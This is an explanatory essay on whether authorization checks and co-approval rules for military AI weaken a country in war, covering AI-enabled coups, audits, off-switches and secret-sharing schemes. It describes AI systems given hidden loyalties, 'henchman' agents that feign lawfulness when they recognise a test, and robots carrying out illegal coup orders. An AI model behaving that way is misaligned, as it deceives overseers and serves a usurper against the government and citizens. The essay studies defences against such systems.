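# Do checks on who may command state AI weaken a country against foreign enemies?

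## Two kinds of limit on state AI, and what it would mean for one of them to cost nothing

States are beginning to hand AI systems work that soldiers, intelligence officers and civil servants used to do. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a post from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, says that Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped US forces with targeting during the fighting with Iran. A government that relies on such systems has to decide who may command them and what they may do to an enemy. People often call both kinds of limit "guardrails", but a government can set one without the other, and the two may weaken a country by very different amounts in a war.

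Suppose a country has several thousand armed drones under AI control, and they receive one order to strike an invading fleet and another to surround the national parliament.

An *authorization check* limits who may direct an AI system, and through what procedure. Before the system acts on an order, it verifies that the order came from a person entitled to give it, through the required procedure and within that person's powers. An order that meets these conditions is a *legitimate order*. A general who wants to depose the government has no power to send drones to parliament, so a working check would stop the drones from being sent. A *conduct limit* restricts what the system may do, to whom or by what means, whoever gives the order. A rule against sinking any ship with civilians aboard is a conduct limit, and it binds an elected head of government as much as the general.

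The check depends on whether the person giving the order has the authority to give it, not just on the target. It should stop a colonel who uses a stolen code to order the attack on the fleet, even though the fleet is foreign and hostile. It should let the drones surround parliament if the officers in charge of the building's security lawfully ask for protection from a mob.

Conduct limits plainly take something away from a lawful government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a United States that reassures its rivals by building AI systems that refuse to help "trample" them: no designs for wonder weapons, no devastating cyberattacks, no elaborate influence operations abroad. A president who followed every procedure would still get a refusal. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* imagines something milder, a drone that accompanies infantry and passes them information about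 civilians in time to prevent violations of the law of armed conflict. Whatever the merits of such limits, their cost in war is a fair thing to ask about. Authorization checks look different, because on paper they leave a lawful government every option it had. (Some rules fit neither kind neatly, such as a requirement that the legislature vote before any attack abroad.)

### Why anyone wants the checks

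The case for these limits starts from how coups work. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, the Forethought researcher Tom Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that a plotter has to convince soldiers that the other soldiers have already sided with him, since nobody wants to be on the losing side of a bloodbath. That is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have won. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest stay in barracks, but that tenth has to be willing, and willing soldiers are hard to find in an established democracy. During South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024, several commanders refused orders, which Forethought thinks probably prevented something worse.

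Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that obedient machines would remove the need for willing people. An *AI-enabled coup* here means a seizure of power by one person or a small group whose AI systems replace the human supporters a coup used to need. The simplest tool for one is a *fully obedient system*, which carries out any order from whoever controls it, without checking whether the order is authorized or legal. A subtler tool is a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve someone other than its official principal. In one of the report's scenarios, the head of a government AI project gives every new military system a secret loyalty to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the project head has combat robots surround the White House, and the generals cannot call them off. *AI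 Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own models internally, also contrasts the many conspirators of a traditional coup with the few that an AI-enabled one would need.

In Davidson's most plausible scenario, tension with China rises and the United States rushes AI into its forces. The president argues that military AI obviously follows the commander-in-chief and that no drone has ever reviewed the legality of its instructions before, and wins over critics' objections. The president can then use the AI, without any hidden code, to clear a protest that human soldiers would have refused to clear. Davidson thinks this command structure might even be lawful under a literal reading of the US Constitution, though he considers it contrary to the document's evident purpose. Checking only who gave the order would not help, because it really does come from the president.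 The drones would have to establish that the order is within the president's powers, which is much harder for a machine.

Nobody knows how likely any of this is. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent and called the number "very made up". The argument depends on machines that can fully replace soldiers, but they would not have to replace every soldier. As Forethought points out, past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

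A government already in office can also turn AI on its own citizens, and human reluctance has restrained this kind of abuse as well as coups. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, describes a president who trails in the polls and secretly orders a team of military AI cyber agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. The paper calls such systems "AI henchmen" and instead proposes *law-following AI*, agents that obey their users only within the law.

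Another danger is the rogue commander, who may not want to overthrow the government but uses the force in his charge without orders, or against them. This danger grows with the amount of force one person can direct. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that a very small group or even a single leader could control an army of 10 million drones, as Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10 million-drone army* (2026) reports.

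Rulers have long needed armed forces strong enough to protect them, but forces that strong can also remove them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on threats to civilian control of AI, cites research on one traditional remedy, dividing coercive power among rival bodies so that none can easily seize the state. But a divided army is harder to use in a war. Authorization checks are appealing partly because they seem to protect against a takeover without dividing the forces.

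### The claim that the checks are free abroad

Written out as an argument, the claim goes like this:

1. An authorization check blocks an order only if the person who gives it lacks the authority to give it in that way.
2. A legitimate government at war gives its orders through people who have that authority.
3. So the check blocks no order that a legitimate government would give against a foreign enemy.
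4. A force that loses none of the orders its government would give loses none of its strength.
5. Therefore the check costs nothing against a foreign enemy.

Two proposals come close to this by setting limits according to the target. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued for denying democracies some AI tools at home, but treated the same tools as legitimate against autocracies abroad, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He was more hesitant about autonomous weapons, and worried mainly that too few people would have "fingers on the button". Forethought, more speculatively, suggests a rule that would allow fully autonomous weapons to operate only in foreign countries, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems. Only human soldiers could deal with a domestic insurrection. This rule would apply whoever gave the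 order, so strictly it is a conduct limit, but it would not restrict the war abroad.

Two of the argument's premises are weak. Premise 1 describes a check that never makes a mistake. Premise 4 assumes that a force can lose strength only by losing orders, which is false for any weapon that has to act in time. The check exists to determine which orders are legitimate, so the drones must run it on the order to strike the fleet as well as the order to surround parliament. Any delay, dependence on working communications or exposure to attack that the check introduces therefore affects the lawful order too. This doesn't show that the military disadvantage is large, but its size depends on engineering and circumstance, and the definition of a legitimate order cannot settle it.

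### Three rival positions

The harshest objection to the claim is that any check slows a force down, and that a slower force loses to a fully obedient rival. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, has come close to saying this officially. In his January 9, 2026 memorandum on the Department of War's AI strategy, he wrote that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.) According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he has also said that the department now treats barriers to testing and to authority to operate as "operational risks", and he has set up a team that can waive requirements not set by statute.

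These remarks concern how fast the department gets AI into service, not how fast a drone already in service carries out an order, and a country could be quick at one and slow at the other. Fully obedient forces may also be rarer among a country's enemies than the objection implies, at least if "fully obedient" means obedient to anyone who gets hold of the controls. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, quotes a Russian diplomat who told a United Nations debate in 2023 that many delegations put human control first but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". That is evidence that a rival will not accept much restraint on what its weapons do, but poor evidence that its ruler does not mind which generals can command them. Autocrats have more reason than most rulers to fear their own armies, and Forethought expects that advanced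 AI could help someone seize an autocratic state as well as a democratic one.

Others grant that the checks have drawbacks but think they are worth having. O'Keefe and colleagues, the clearest example, write that from the user's point of view every built-in legal constraint is "a tax on the principal's goals", and that some loss of government efficiency "may be worth it in some cases" to prevent tyranny. They acknowledge that if the US government hesitates to adopt AI agents, foreign competitors "might show no such qualms", and the government may then feel that it has little choice but to follow. They conclude that designing the agents to follow the law would let the government adopt them, and that this is better than keeping them out of government. They also expect the loss of efficiency to shrink. A system that had to consult a human lawyer on every legal question would be far less efficient,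 but they think AI systems will be able to give good legal advice at machine speed by the time such agents are widely used.

Forethought belongs in this group too, though more uneasily. It concedes that it looks difficult to design rules that robustly prevent AI-enabled coups "without imposing significant costs to productivity". It adds that rules that reduce productivity are harder to introduce and easier for a would-be autocrat to remove, because he can point to the lost productivity. A footnote to Forethought's post on government deployment acknowledges that some of the rules may slow adoption. "Protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition," it reads, and the post favours proposals that add real safeguards without much loss of capability.

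The last position is that checks make a force stronger. Fewer people openly hold it, but the same literature contains support for it. Forethought warns that foreign adversaries could hack into AI projects and insert secret loyalties, and that if one project's AI designs most of a country's military systems, a few shared flaws could leave most of them vulnerable. A fully obedient force obeys whoever holds the controls, and in a war the enemy will try to seize them, so a check that stops a domestic plotter might also stop a foreign intruder.

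Behind this is the older question of whether a country fights better when power is concentrated or divided. Filan raised it with Davidson on AXRP. He suggested that an AI-enabled coup might unify a military behind one purpose and give it excellent planning, and so a significant advantage over armies whose members were less ruthless and wanted slightly different things. He also suggested the opposite, that some dispersion of power generally makes things run better. Davidson did not choose between the two, but replied that in a United States without a coup, many groups hold power and some of them care about democracy, trade and friendly countries, while American companies compete to sell AI abroad and so keep its price down. A dictator could override all of that. Such a country might become more bellicose, he said, and "could actually do so more effectively". He added that a dictator might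 even keep the efficiency of markets by placing loyal AIs at important decision points, but that he had not thought much about whether this would work.

Both stories come from a conversation, and neither man offered evidence for them. Filan also compared an army after a coup with armies that had not been through one, which is not the comparison that matters for checks. He had in mind the unity of every unit acting on one plan, but a lawful government could get that unity from the same machines. A drone force that obeys only legitimate orders would carry them out as uniformly as a fully obedient force would, but a usurper could not use it.

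### A way to count the cost

Each of these positions is a guess about quantities, and it helps to write the quantities down. For each legitimate order, compare a force that has the check with the same force without it. The expected cost of the check is

C = (r + u)V + D(t) + X − B

where

- r is the chance of a *wrongful refusal*, that is, a refusal by the AI system to carry out a legitimate order;
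- u is the chance that the system cannot complete the check, for instance because a communications link is down;
- V is the value of the action, meaning how much better off the country is if the order takes effect than if it does not;
- D(t) is the loss from a delay of length t;
- X is the expected loss from enemy exploitation of the check, such as an attack on the people whose approval it needs;
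- B is the expected loss that the country avoids because hijacked or unauthorized orders fail.

The chances r and u can be added because an order that the system never finished checking does not also count as a refusal. The delay matters only for orders that get through, so D(t) slightly overstates the loss, but the difference is negligible when r and u are small. The time t is the extra time the check adds. Human staffs also take time over orders, so a check that replaces an hour of their work might make t negative.

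The check is free, or better than free, when C is zero or less, which means that

B ≥ (r + u)V + D(t) + X.

This can happen in two ways. One is for every term on the right to be zero: the system never refuses wrongly, the check always runs to the end, the delay never matters and the enemy can do nothing with it. The claim that checks do not weaken a country abroad implicitly assumes all of this. The argument about which orders a check is supposed to block affects only r, and only the value r would have in a perfect system. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes making AI systems reliably refuse certain kinds of request as an unsolved technical problem. The same unreliability would make r larger than zero and B smaller than the check's designers hoped, since a system that wrongly refuses some lawful orders will probably also accept some unlawful ones.

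The other way is for B to outweigh the terms on the right, even though they are real. If B includes the value of remaining a democracy, it will outweigh them for almost any check that works, but that doesn't tell us whether the country is weaker against its enemies. To answer that question, B should include only the losses in the contest with foreign powers that the check prevents: drones that an intruder turns on their own side, a war that a rogue commander starts, forces that a coup pulls away from the front. O'Keefe and colleagues can then be right that a check is worth having even though C, counted this way, is above zero. Filan's two stories also affect the size of B. It would be smaller if a coup produced a better army, since preventing the coup would give up some military strength, and larger if dispersed power runs better.

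The formula leaves out the months that designing and testing a check may add before a system enters service. This delay would weaken the whole force before it receives its first order, and it is the main subject of Hegseth's remarks and Forethought's footnote.

Whether the check is worth having depends heavily on the mission, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the strike on the fleet is worth 100 units, r is half a percent and u is 1 percent. Failed orders then lose an average of 1.5 units per order. The fleet is a day away, so a few minutes' delay loses little, say 0.5 units, and enemy exploitation adds 0.2, for a total of 2.2. Suppose also that a hijacked order would do 10,000 units of damage to the country and that the check stops nine such orders in ten, which saves an average of 9,000 units per attempt. The check then breaks even if the enemy attempts about one hijacking for every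 4,100 legitimate orders. If the same drones had to shoot down incoming missiles instead, a few seconds' delay might lose 40 units. With everything else unchanged, the total would rise to 41.7, and the check would break even only if there were about one hijacking attempt for every 216 legitimate orders.

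## How an AI system could check an order before acting on it

Most of the terms in that formula depend on what happens between someone giving an order and a machine acting on it. Suppose the admiral who commands the country's navy orders 200 of the drones to strike the invading fleet. Before they launch, something has to establish that the order came from her, that she still holds her post, that the post authorizes her to order this strike, and that the strike is legal. The government will also want a record of what happened and a way to call the drones back.

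*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) outlines a design in which AI models produce analysis and options but cannot trigger an attack. A separate layer of software, owned by the state, applies restrictions. Another layer holds any consequential action until a designated person or body approves it, and a last one logs everything. The paper is conceptual and reports no tests. It also deals with advice that goes up from a model to a commander, whereas the admiral's order goes down to the machine. But one of its ideas applies in both directions, which is to have one part of the system plan an action and a different part decide whether it may go ahead, so that a flaw or a secret loyalty in the planning model does not automatically disable the check.

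### Checks that ordinary software can run

The admiral's order reaches the drone with a digital signature, a number that her device calculates from the text of the order and a secret key. Software on the drone uses a matching public key to confirm that her device signed the order and that nobody has altered it since. The software either returns the signer's name or rejects the order, and the check takes a few thousandths of a second on a modest processor.

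A valid signature proves that someone used the admiral's key, but not that she gave the order. A thief may have the device that holds the key, or someone may be forcing her to sign at gunpoint. The check can also block a genuine order, because devices break, certificates expire and security officers sometimes cancel the wrong key. An enemy who records a genuine order could transmit it again a week later, so each order needs a time stamp. But a drone whose clock has drifted may then reject a fresh order as stale.

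Once the software has a name, it looks up that person's post in a register of officeholders. The lookup is simple, but somebody has to keep the register up to date. If the government dismissed an admiral this morning and the drones still carry yesterday's list, they will obey her. They may also refuse a deputy who took over an hour ago, after a missile killed his commander. This second error is especially dangerous in war, when commanders die and their successors have to act at once. A plotter could also target the register, since anyone who can edit it can promote himself.

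The third check compares the order with the powers of the office. It takes in the post and the details of the order, such as the place, the weapon and the number of drones, and returns "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". Fixed rules can handle much of this. For example, the admiral may strike inside a declared combat zone but not outside it, and may commit up to 300 drones without further approval. Engineers can test such rules exhaustively because the same input always gives the same output, and the person giving the order cannot change the result by arguing.

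The same rigidity makes the rules crude. If the enemy fleet turns and stops two miles outside the combat zone, the drones refuse an order that a sensible government would want them to obey. A larger zone avoids this but permits more orders that the admiral should not give. A plotter can also stay within the rules for a long time. He might send drones to a base near the capital for maintenance, then load them with live ammunition for an exercise.

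### Legal judgment and the law-following design

No one can reduce the legality of an order to coordinates and ceilings, because legal texts are full of words such as "reasonable" and "necessary". According to O'Keefe and colleagues, earlier legal scholars tended to assume that computers could not interpret such language, so they imagined translating a small, fixed set of legal rules into code before a system went into service. O'Keefe and colleagues think AI progress has undermined that assumption. Models can already read statutes, reason about them with some reliability and search for changes in the law. A trained model could check the admiral's order against the relevant law and the known facts about the fleet, then clear the order, refuse it or refer it to a human lawyer.

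Such a model can handle a case that nobody wrote a rule for. But because it learned its behaviour from examples, nobody can list in advance which inputs will lead it to refuse a lawful order or accept an unlawful one. Its answer also depends on the facts it receives. If a plotter who controls the intelligence reports describes the people inside parliament as foreign commandos, the model might approve an attack on them even if its legal reasoning is sound.

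Law-following AI is a proposal for how such a model should treat the law when the law conflicts with what its user wants. The agent is loyal, meaning that it consistently acts for its principal's benefit and follows its principal's instructions, but it treats the law as a side-constraint, a limit it does not cross however much its principal would gain. An "AI henchman" is equally loyal but obeys the law only when breaking it is likely to hurt its principal. *Law-Following AI* compares it to a drug smuggler who carefully obeys the traffic laws because a police stop would expose the cargo. A henchman in control of the drones would have little reason to obey the law if it served a plotter who expected to control the courts by the end of the week, since the plotter would have little to fear from them.

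Designers would have to state explicitly that the law takes priority over the head of state's orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which has priority, and in some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders that could enable a coup.

O'Keefe and colleagues want law-following AI agents to obey foundational laws above all, such as the central parts of criminal and constitutional law, rather than literally every law. They would sometimes let an agent take an action that it judged might be illegal. This latitude matters in war, where facts are uncertain and an agent that refused at the first legal doubt could be nearly useless, but it also gives a plotter some chance of getting an illegal order carried out. The law of armed conflict forbids some attacks no matter who orders them, so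 a law-following drone would enforce certain limits on conduct as well as check authorization.

O'Keefe and colleagues would require anyone who wants to deploy an AI agent in government to demonstrate first that it follows the law. They argue that the usual alternative, holding people liable for harm afterwards, works badly against a state because immunity doctrines often protect officials and the government itself. But it is unclear what would count as a demonstration. An AI henchman breaks the law when it expects to get away with it, so a capable one would behave lawfully in any test that it recognized as a test. A high score on a military law exam would show that the system can identify an illegal order, but the system might still obey one.

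Forethought recommends going beyond tests of behaviour to alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has hidden objectives. Auditors would get comprehensive access to the model's internal workings and training data. Ideally, they would also see the training code and its change history, because inserting a secret loyalty may require unusual techniques that leave traces there. Forethought also says that auditors need better methods for detecting secret loyalties, so an audit today would give a government evidence about a model's loyalties but could not make it certain of them.

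Forethought's candidate rules for military AI also start with systems that comply with applicable law and robustly refuse orders to break it. The group admits to "significant uncertainty" about which specific rules would work best. It wants many independent parties to red-team each system before deployment, which means attacking it with a very wide range of scenarios. It also wants governments to buy autonomous weapons from several suppliers that don't all rely on AI from the same project. Otherwise, drones from five different manufacturers could all have the same hidden loyalty. The rules would also cover general-purpose robots that someone could quickly turn into soldiers, because a machine's capabilities matter more than its intended use.

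Some orders will remain unclear however the rules are worded, and Forethought considers three ways of handling them. Developers could train the AI to infer what a rule's author meant, but this would give the author enormous power, since other readers might not know his real intentions. They could train it to predict how an official committee, such as a court, would rule. But the committee could then stage a coup of its own, whereas today's soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that baselessly gave itself the president's powers. Or the AI could make its own reasonable reading of the text, which would encourage people to look for loopholes. Forethought most firmly recommends using great effort and computing power to search for edge cases before deployment, including absurd and politically controversial ones. Most of that work can happen in peacetime, which affects how much the checks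 would weaken a country against foreign enemies.

### The rules that AI companies publish

Developers of leading models already publish documents that describe how they want the models to behave, and Forethought recommends that these include rules against helping with coups. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, includes such a rule. Claude must never help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy, even if Anthropic asks it to. But Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges in it that some specialized models do not fully fit, so a version built for a defence ministry could operate under different rules.

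OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, the company promises not to let anyone use its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes. OpenAI says these principles guide all deployments of its models, which, read literally, includes government ones. The principles cover much of what a usurper might do once in power, but they fit the early stages of a coup less well, when an officer might quietly move drones towards the capital without yet persecuting anyone.

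Microsoft joined them on September 14, 2026 with a draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct", meant to guide its model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft bars Microsoft's in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Each of these rules would help with an authorization check, which is worthless if a drone finds a way around it. But obedience to a shutdown command protects a lawful government only if no one else can send the command. A usurper with the right codes could ground the forces that oppose him.

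All of these rules shape a trained model's judgment, so they share that judgment's weaknesses. They also depend on cruder checks made beforehand. A model that sees only the text of a request cannot tell an admiral from someone claiming to be one. To apply a rule against helping people take power illegitimately, the model needs reliable information about who is asking and what office that person holds. Signatures and registers can supply this information.

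### Records and off-switches

If the order passes, the drones launch and the system writes a record. Wei and Shu would log which model and version the system used, what instructions it received, which rules it triggered, where humans intervened and what happened. For a strike, the record should also contain the order itself, its signature and the version of the register that the drones consulted. Writing the record takes almost no time and can happen while the drones are in the air.

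For AI research with both legitimate and dangerous uses, Forethought suggests allowing the work by default, logging it, and later checking it against the official duties of the person who requested it. The same procedure in the armed forces could expose a plotter who keeps sending armed drones to bases near the capital. He has the authority to order each movement, but a reviewer who sees twelve in a month can ask why his job requires them.

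Reviewing logs later does little against a plot that succeeds in an afternoon, because the plotters will then control the logs and the reviewers. Reviewers can also miss a suspicious pattern among millions of entries, or wrongly suspect an honest officer. Investigating that officer would not block any order, but it might make other officers hesitate over lawful ones. Logging is therefore the check that interferes least with fighting a war, but it works best against slow preparations and against people who expect to answer to the same government next year.

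The last safeguard is a way to stop an action that has begun. Forethought wants autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that a human controls and that is more or less hard-coded. A *neural network*, the kind of program behind current AI models, learns from examples and may behave unexpectedly in situations unlike those in its training, so the switch should not depend on it. A simple circuit could cut power to the weapon when it receives a valid code, whether or not the network recognizes a coup.

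The code must itself pass an identity check, or anyone, including an enemy, could ground the force. The switch also fails to stop the drones if jamming blocks the signal or if they are seconds from impact when it arrives. It protects against the admiral's strike only during the few hours of flight, because a missile can't be recalled once it has hit a ship.

Designers must also decide what happens when a check cannot finish, for example because the drone has lost contact with the register. The system can *fail closed*, which means it refuses to act, or *fail open*, which means it goes ahead anyway. Wei and Shu say that failing closed may be safer, but a force that always does so is "strategically brittle" if it has no workable fallback. They want designers to specify degraded modes in advance. In the formula, failing open brings u, the chance that an unfinished check blocks a lawful order,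 close to zero. It also shrinks B, the benefit from stopping hijacked orders, because an intruder could get past the check by breaking the link it relies on. A middle course would let a drone that has lost contact use its last copy of the register for a fixed number of hours, and only for orders inside the combat zone.

### What can be finished before a war

Only the checking left to do when the order arrives adds to t, the delay in the formula. Much of the other work can be done months or years earlier.

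| Step | Before the war | When the order arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Issue keys and devices, including to deputies | Verify the signature |
| Office | Settle the line of succession and load the register onto each drone | Look up the name and apply recent changes |
| Powers | Draw zones and set ceilings on force | Compare the order with them |
| Legality | Have lawyers review standing plans, and test the model on edge cases | Match the order to a plan, and judge whatever does not match |
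| Record | Set up secure storage and appoint reviewers | Write the entry while the drones fly |
| Stopping | Install and rehearse the off-switch | Keep a channel open |

Doing the legal work in peacetime saves the most time. A government that fears an invasion can write a plan for striking the fleet, have lawyers and commanders review it line by line, and store the approved version on the drones. When the admiral invokes the plan, software has to confirm that her order matches it and that its conditions hold, for instance that the ships have crossed a certain line. In peacetime, auditors can also check the drones' AI model for secret loyalties, and developers can prove what they can about it. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a model straight after training, keeping copies in several safe places and regularly comparing the model with them. This would give some assurance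 that nobody has altered a drone's model between the audit and the battle.

Some more invented numbers show how the delay might look. Say the software checks take a tenth of a second for every order, and 95 percent of orders match an approved plan. The other 5 percent go to a trained model that takes 20 seconds, and the model passes a tenth of those to a human lawyer who takes ten minutes more. The average delay is

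t = 0.1 + (0.05 × 20) + (0.005 × 600) = 4.1 seconds.

Three seconds of the 4.1-second average come from the one order in 200 that reaches the lawyer. The delay matters little for a strike on a fleet a day away. But the average is a poor guide for faster missions, because orders that fit no plan arise in situations nobody foresaw, and an enemy who has studied the plans will try to create those situations.

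The check would weaken missile defence much less if the legal work were done beforehand. In the earlier example, a delay of a few seconds lost 40 units per order because the drones ran the full check before every shot. The government could instead approve in advance the shooting down of any object that flies like a missile towards a defended area. An authorized officer would pass the check once, when switching the defence on, and the drones would then fire without repeating it. If this cuts the loss from delay to 0.5 units, the total loss per order from the check is no greater than it was for the strike on the fleet.

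Advance approval is risky because the lawyers can approve a plan only for the circumstances they imagine. The fleet may arrive with a hospital ship in the middle of it, or the object that flies like a missile may be an airliner in trouble. A trained model in the drones therefore still has to judge whether the situation fits the plan, in the seconds that the plan was supposed to save. Plans for emergencies at home are even more dangerous. A government may well keep an approved plan for sealing off the parliament building during a terrorist attack, and a plotter with the authority to invoke it could seal off parliament by falsely reporting an attack.

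## Requiring several people to approve an order

The plotter who seals off parliament under an approved emergency plan succeeds because nobody else has to agree to the order. Forethought proposes two ways to keep any one person from controlling enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

### Dividing the weapons or sharing the decision

*Divided command* gives each junior officer a small group of weapons. A senior commander can use a large force only by giving orders to those officers, any of whom can refuse, as officers can today. Suppose thirty officers control 100 drones each. The admiral needs two of them to send 200 drones at the fleet, while a plotter needs ten to hold the capital with 1,000 drones. If each officer independently has a 1 in 10 chance of being willing to join the plotter, the chance that at least ten are willing is about 1 in 2,200. But real officers don't choose independently.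 If Singh is right that plotters succeed by convincing soldiers that others have already joined, the tenth officer will be much easier to win over than the first.

Divided command is fast on a small scale, because an officer with her own drones can answer a local attack without asking anyone. Large attacks are harder because several officers have to agree on the timing. Drones that attack a warship, for example, may have to arrive from several directions within a few seconds of each other, or the ship will shoot them down one by one. If one of the officers is out of contact, 100 drones stay on the ground.

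*Co-approval* is a rule that an order takes effect only when a set number of people have approved it. Forethought would let a large group of weapons act as one under such a rule. Larger changes in strategic objectives could need more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. The weapons are easier to coordinate because they all follow the same plan, but every order under the rule has to wait for the approvals, including an order to answer a local attack.

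The court would be useful against a genuine presidential order that exceeds the president's powers. If a strike needs the court's consent, an enemy can block it by jamming the court's communications. If the strike goes ahead unless the court objects within four hours, jamming can't block it, but a plotter could jam the court to stop it from objecting. Under either rule, a judge needs time to read the order.

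Rulers afraid of coups have often split their armies into rival forces that do not train together or trust one another, and such armies often fight worse than united ones. Requiring several people to approve an order divides only the decision to use a drone force, so the drones can still train together and carry out a single plan once enough people agree.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026) describes a plan to put the US military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, which should begin operating by October 1, 2027. This would not necessarily let one officer send every drone into battle. The mission in the memo is largely to build and sustain unmanned forces, and a single headquarters could maintain drones whose use required several signatures. The memo directs officials to confer with Congress about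 some of the command's powers by the end of 2026, so lawmakers could ask for such a rule. According to the memo, if Congress passes nothing, the defense secretary can still delegate the authority he already has.

### How a weapon can tell that enough people agree

A drone that checks digital signatures can hold a list of three approvers and act only when it has valid signatures from two of them. Requiring two approvals is harder with a weapon unlocked by a single secret code, because anyone who knows the code can use it alone. The code must be split among three officers so that it takes any two of them to reconstruct it.

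Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, solved this problem with geometry. Suppose the code is 7. A straight line starts at height 7 at position 0 and rises by 4 with each step, so its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 11, 15 and 19. Three officers each receive one of those points. The first and third officers can work out that the line rises by 8 over two steps, or 4 per step, so its height at position 0 is 11 − 4 = 7. An officer with only one point learns nothing about the code, because a line through that point can start from any height. The real scheme uses remainders after division by a prime number, which makes this exactly true. If the rule requires k people, a curve of degree k − 1 replaces the line.

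Mechanical locks are an impractical way to require several people's approval. Shamir cites an older puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

The scheme can also account for rank. Simmons, in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, imagines a missile that any two colonels or any three majors can launch, and insists that one colonel and two majors should be able to launch it too. Shamir's method of giving senior people more pieces can produce this rule. If it takes six pieces to reconstruct the code, and each colonel holds three and each major two, then one colonel and two majors have seven. A colonel and one major have five, which is not enough.

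### Approvers out of reach and approvers in the plot

The right number of approvers depends on how likely it is that too few can be reached to approve a lawful order, and that too many may be willing to help a plotter. Suppose each approver is reachable with probability 0.9 and corruptible with probability 0.1, independently of the others. With a single approver, a lawful order can then be approved with probability 0.9, and a plotter can get approval with probability 0.1.

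With a rule that any two of three must approve, the chance that enough approvers are reachable is

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.243 + 0.729 = 0.972.

The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two people can be reachable, and the second covers all three. The chance that a plotter finds enough corruptible approvers is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.

If all three must approve, the plotter's chance of success falls to 0.1³ = 0.001, but the chance that a lawful order goes through also falls, to 0.9³ = 0.729, so the rule blocks more than a quarter of lawful orders. If any one of the three can approve, the rule almost never blocks a lawful order, but the plotter succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

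Requiring two of three approvers is better than relying on one, because it can survive the loss of one honest approver and the corruption of another. Engineers use the same rule in industrial safety equipment, where a controller can fail by shutting a plant down needlessly or by leaving it running in an emergency. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes a design with three controllers that follows the majority to tolerate both kinds of failure.

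Requiring two of three people to approve an order helps only if each approver is reachable more than half the time and corruptible less than half the time. If heavy jamming cut each approver's availability to 0.4, the probability that at least two were available would be 0.352, lower than the 0.4 for a single approver.

A corrupt approver can also do harm by withholding approval, as when an enemy bribes one to ignore the order to strike the fleet. If corruptible approvers never approve lawful orders, each approver is reachable and willing with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A single approver then lets through 81 percent of lawful orders. Requiring two of three approvals lets through about 91 percent, and requiring all three lets through only 53 percent. Shamir warned that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group. He proposed setting the number of approvers and the number of approvals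 required so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block.

On paper, a larger pool does even better, beating unanimity among three on both measures. If any six of twelve approvers can authorize an order, the probability that enough are reachable is 0.99995 and the probability that enough are corruptible is 0.0005. These figures are suspiciously good, and they assume that the twelve people fail independently.

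### How long the replies take

Now suppose that everyone can be reached and only their reply times vary. The admiral asks all her approvers at once, and their reply times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes. Most replies come fairly quickly, and a few take very long. However long she has already waited, an approver who has not yet replied will take another 10 minutes on average.

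A single approver takes 10 minutes on average to reply. If three are asked at once, the first reply arrives after an average of 10/3 = 3.3 minutes, because any of the three may send it. Two people are then left, so the second reply takes another 10/2 = 5 minutes, and the third takes 10 more. Getting two approvals therefore takes 8.3 minutes on average, and getting all three takes 18.3.

| Rule | Chance that enough approvers are reachable | Chance that enough are corruptible | Average wait in minutes |
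|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Any one of three | 0.999 | 0.271 | 3.3 |
| Any two of three | 0.972 | 0.028 | 8.3 |
| All three | 0.729 | 0.001 | 18.3 |
| Any six of twelve | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 6.5 |

Needing approval from any two of three people is faster than needing it from one, because the admiral doesn't have to wait for the slowest reply. Long waits are also rarer. She waits more than half an hour about 5 percent of the time with one approver, 0.7 percent with two of three, and 14 percent with all three. The advantage disappears if she asks one person at a time, since two approvals then take 20 minutes on average.

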